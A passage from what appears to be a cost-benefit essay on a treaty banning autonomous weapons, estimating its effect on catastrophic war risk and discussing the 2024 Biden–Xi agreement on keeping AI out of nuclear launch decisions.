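Some people also credit a weapons ban with keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. If a ban did that too, d for war might be 0.8 instead of 0.2, which would add 0.21 points. But the two problems are separate, and governments have made more progress on nuclear launch, without a treaty banning autonomous weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons as an example of what confidence-building measures can achieve. Founders Pledge attributes the agreement to years of patient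 work and says it funded dialogues between the two countries beforehand, though it has an interest in claiming some of the credit.

The opposite error is to treat a small reduction as zero. A reduction of 0.32 percentage points means the ban would prevent a catastrophe in roughly 1 case out of 300. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the ban would save about 2 million lives on average, even after subtracting 0.1 points for the ban's harms.
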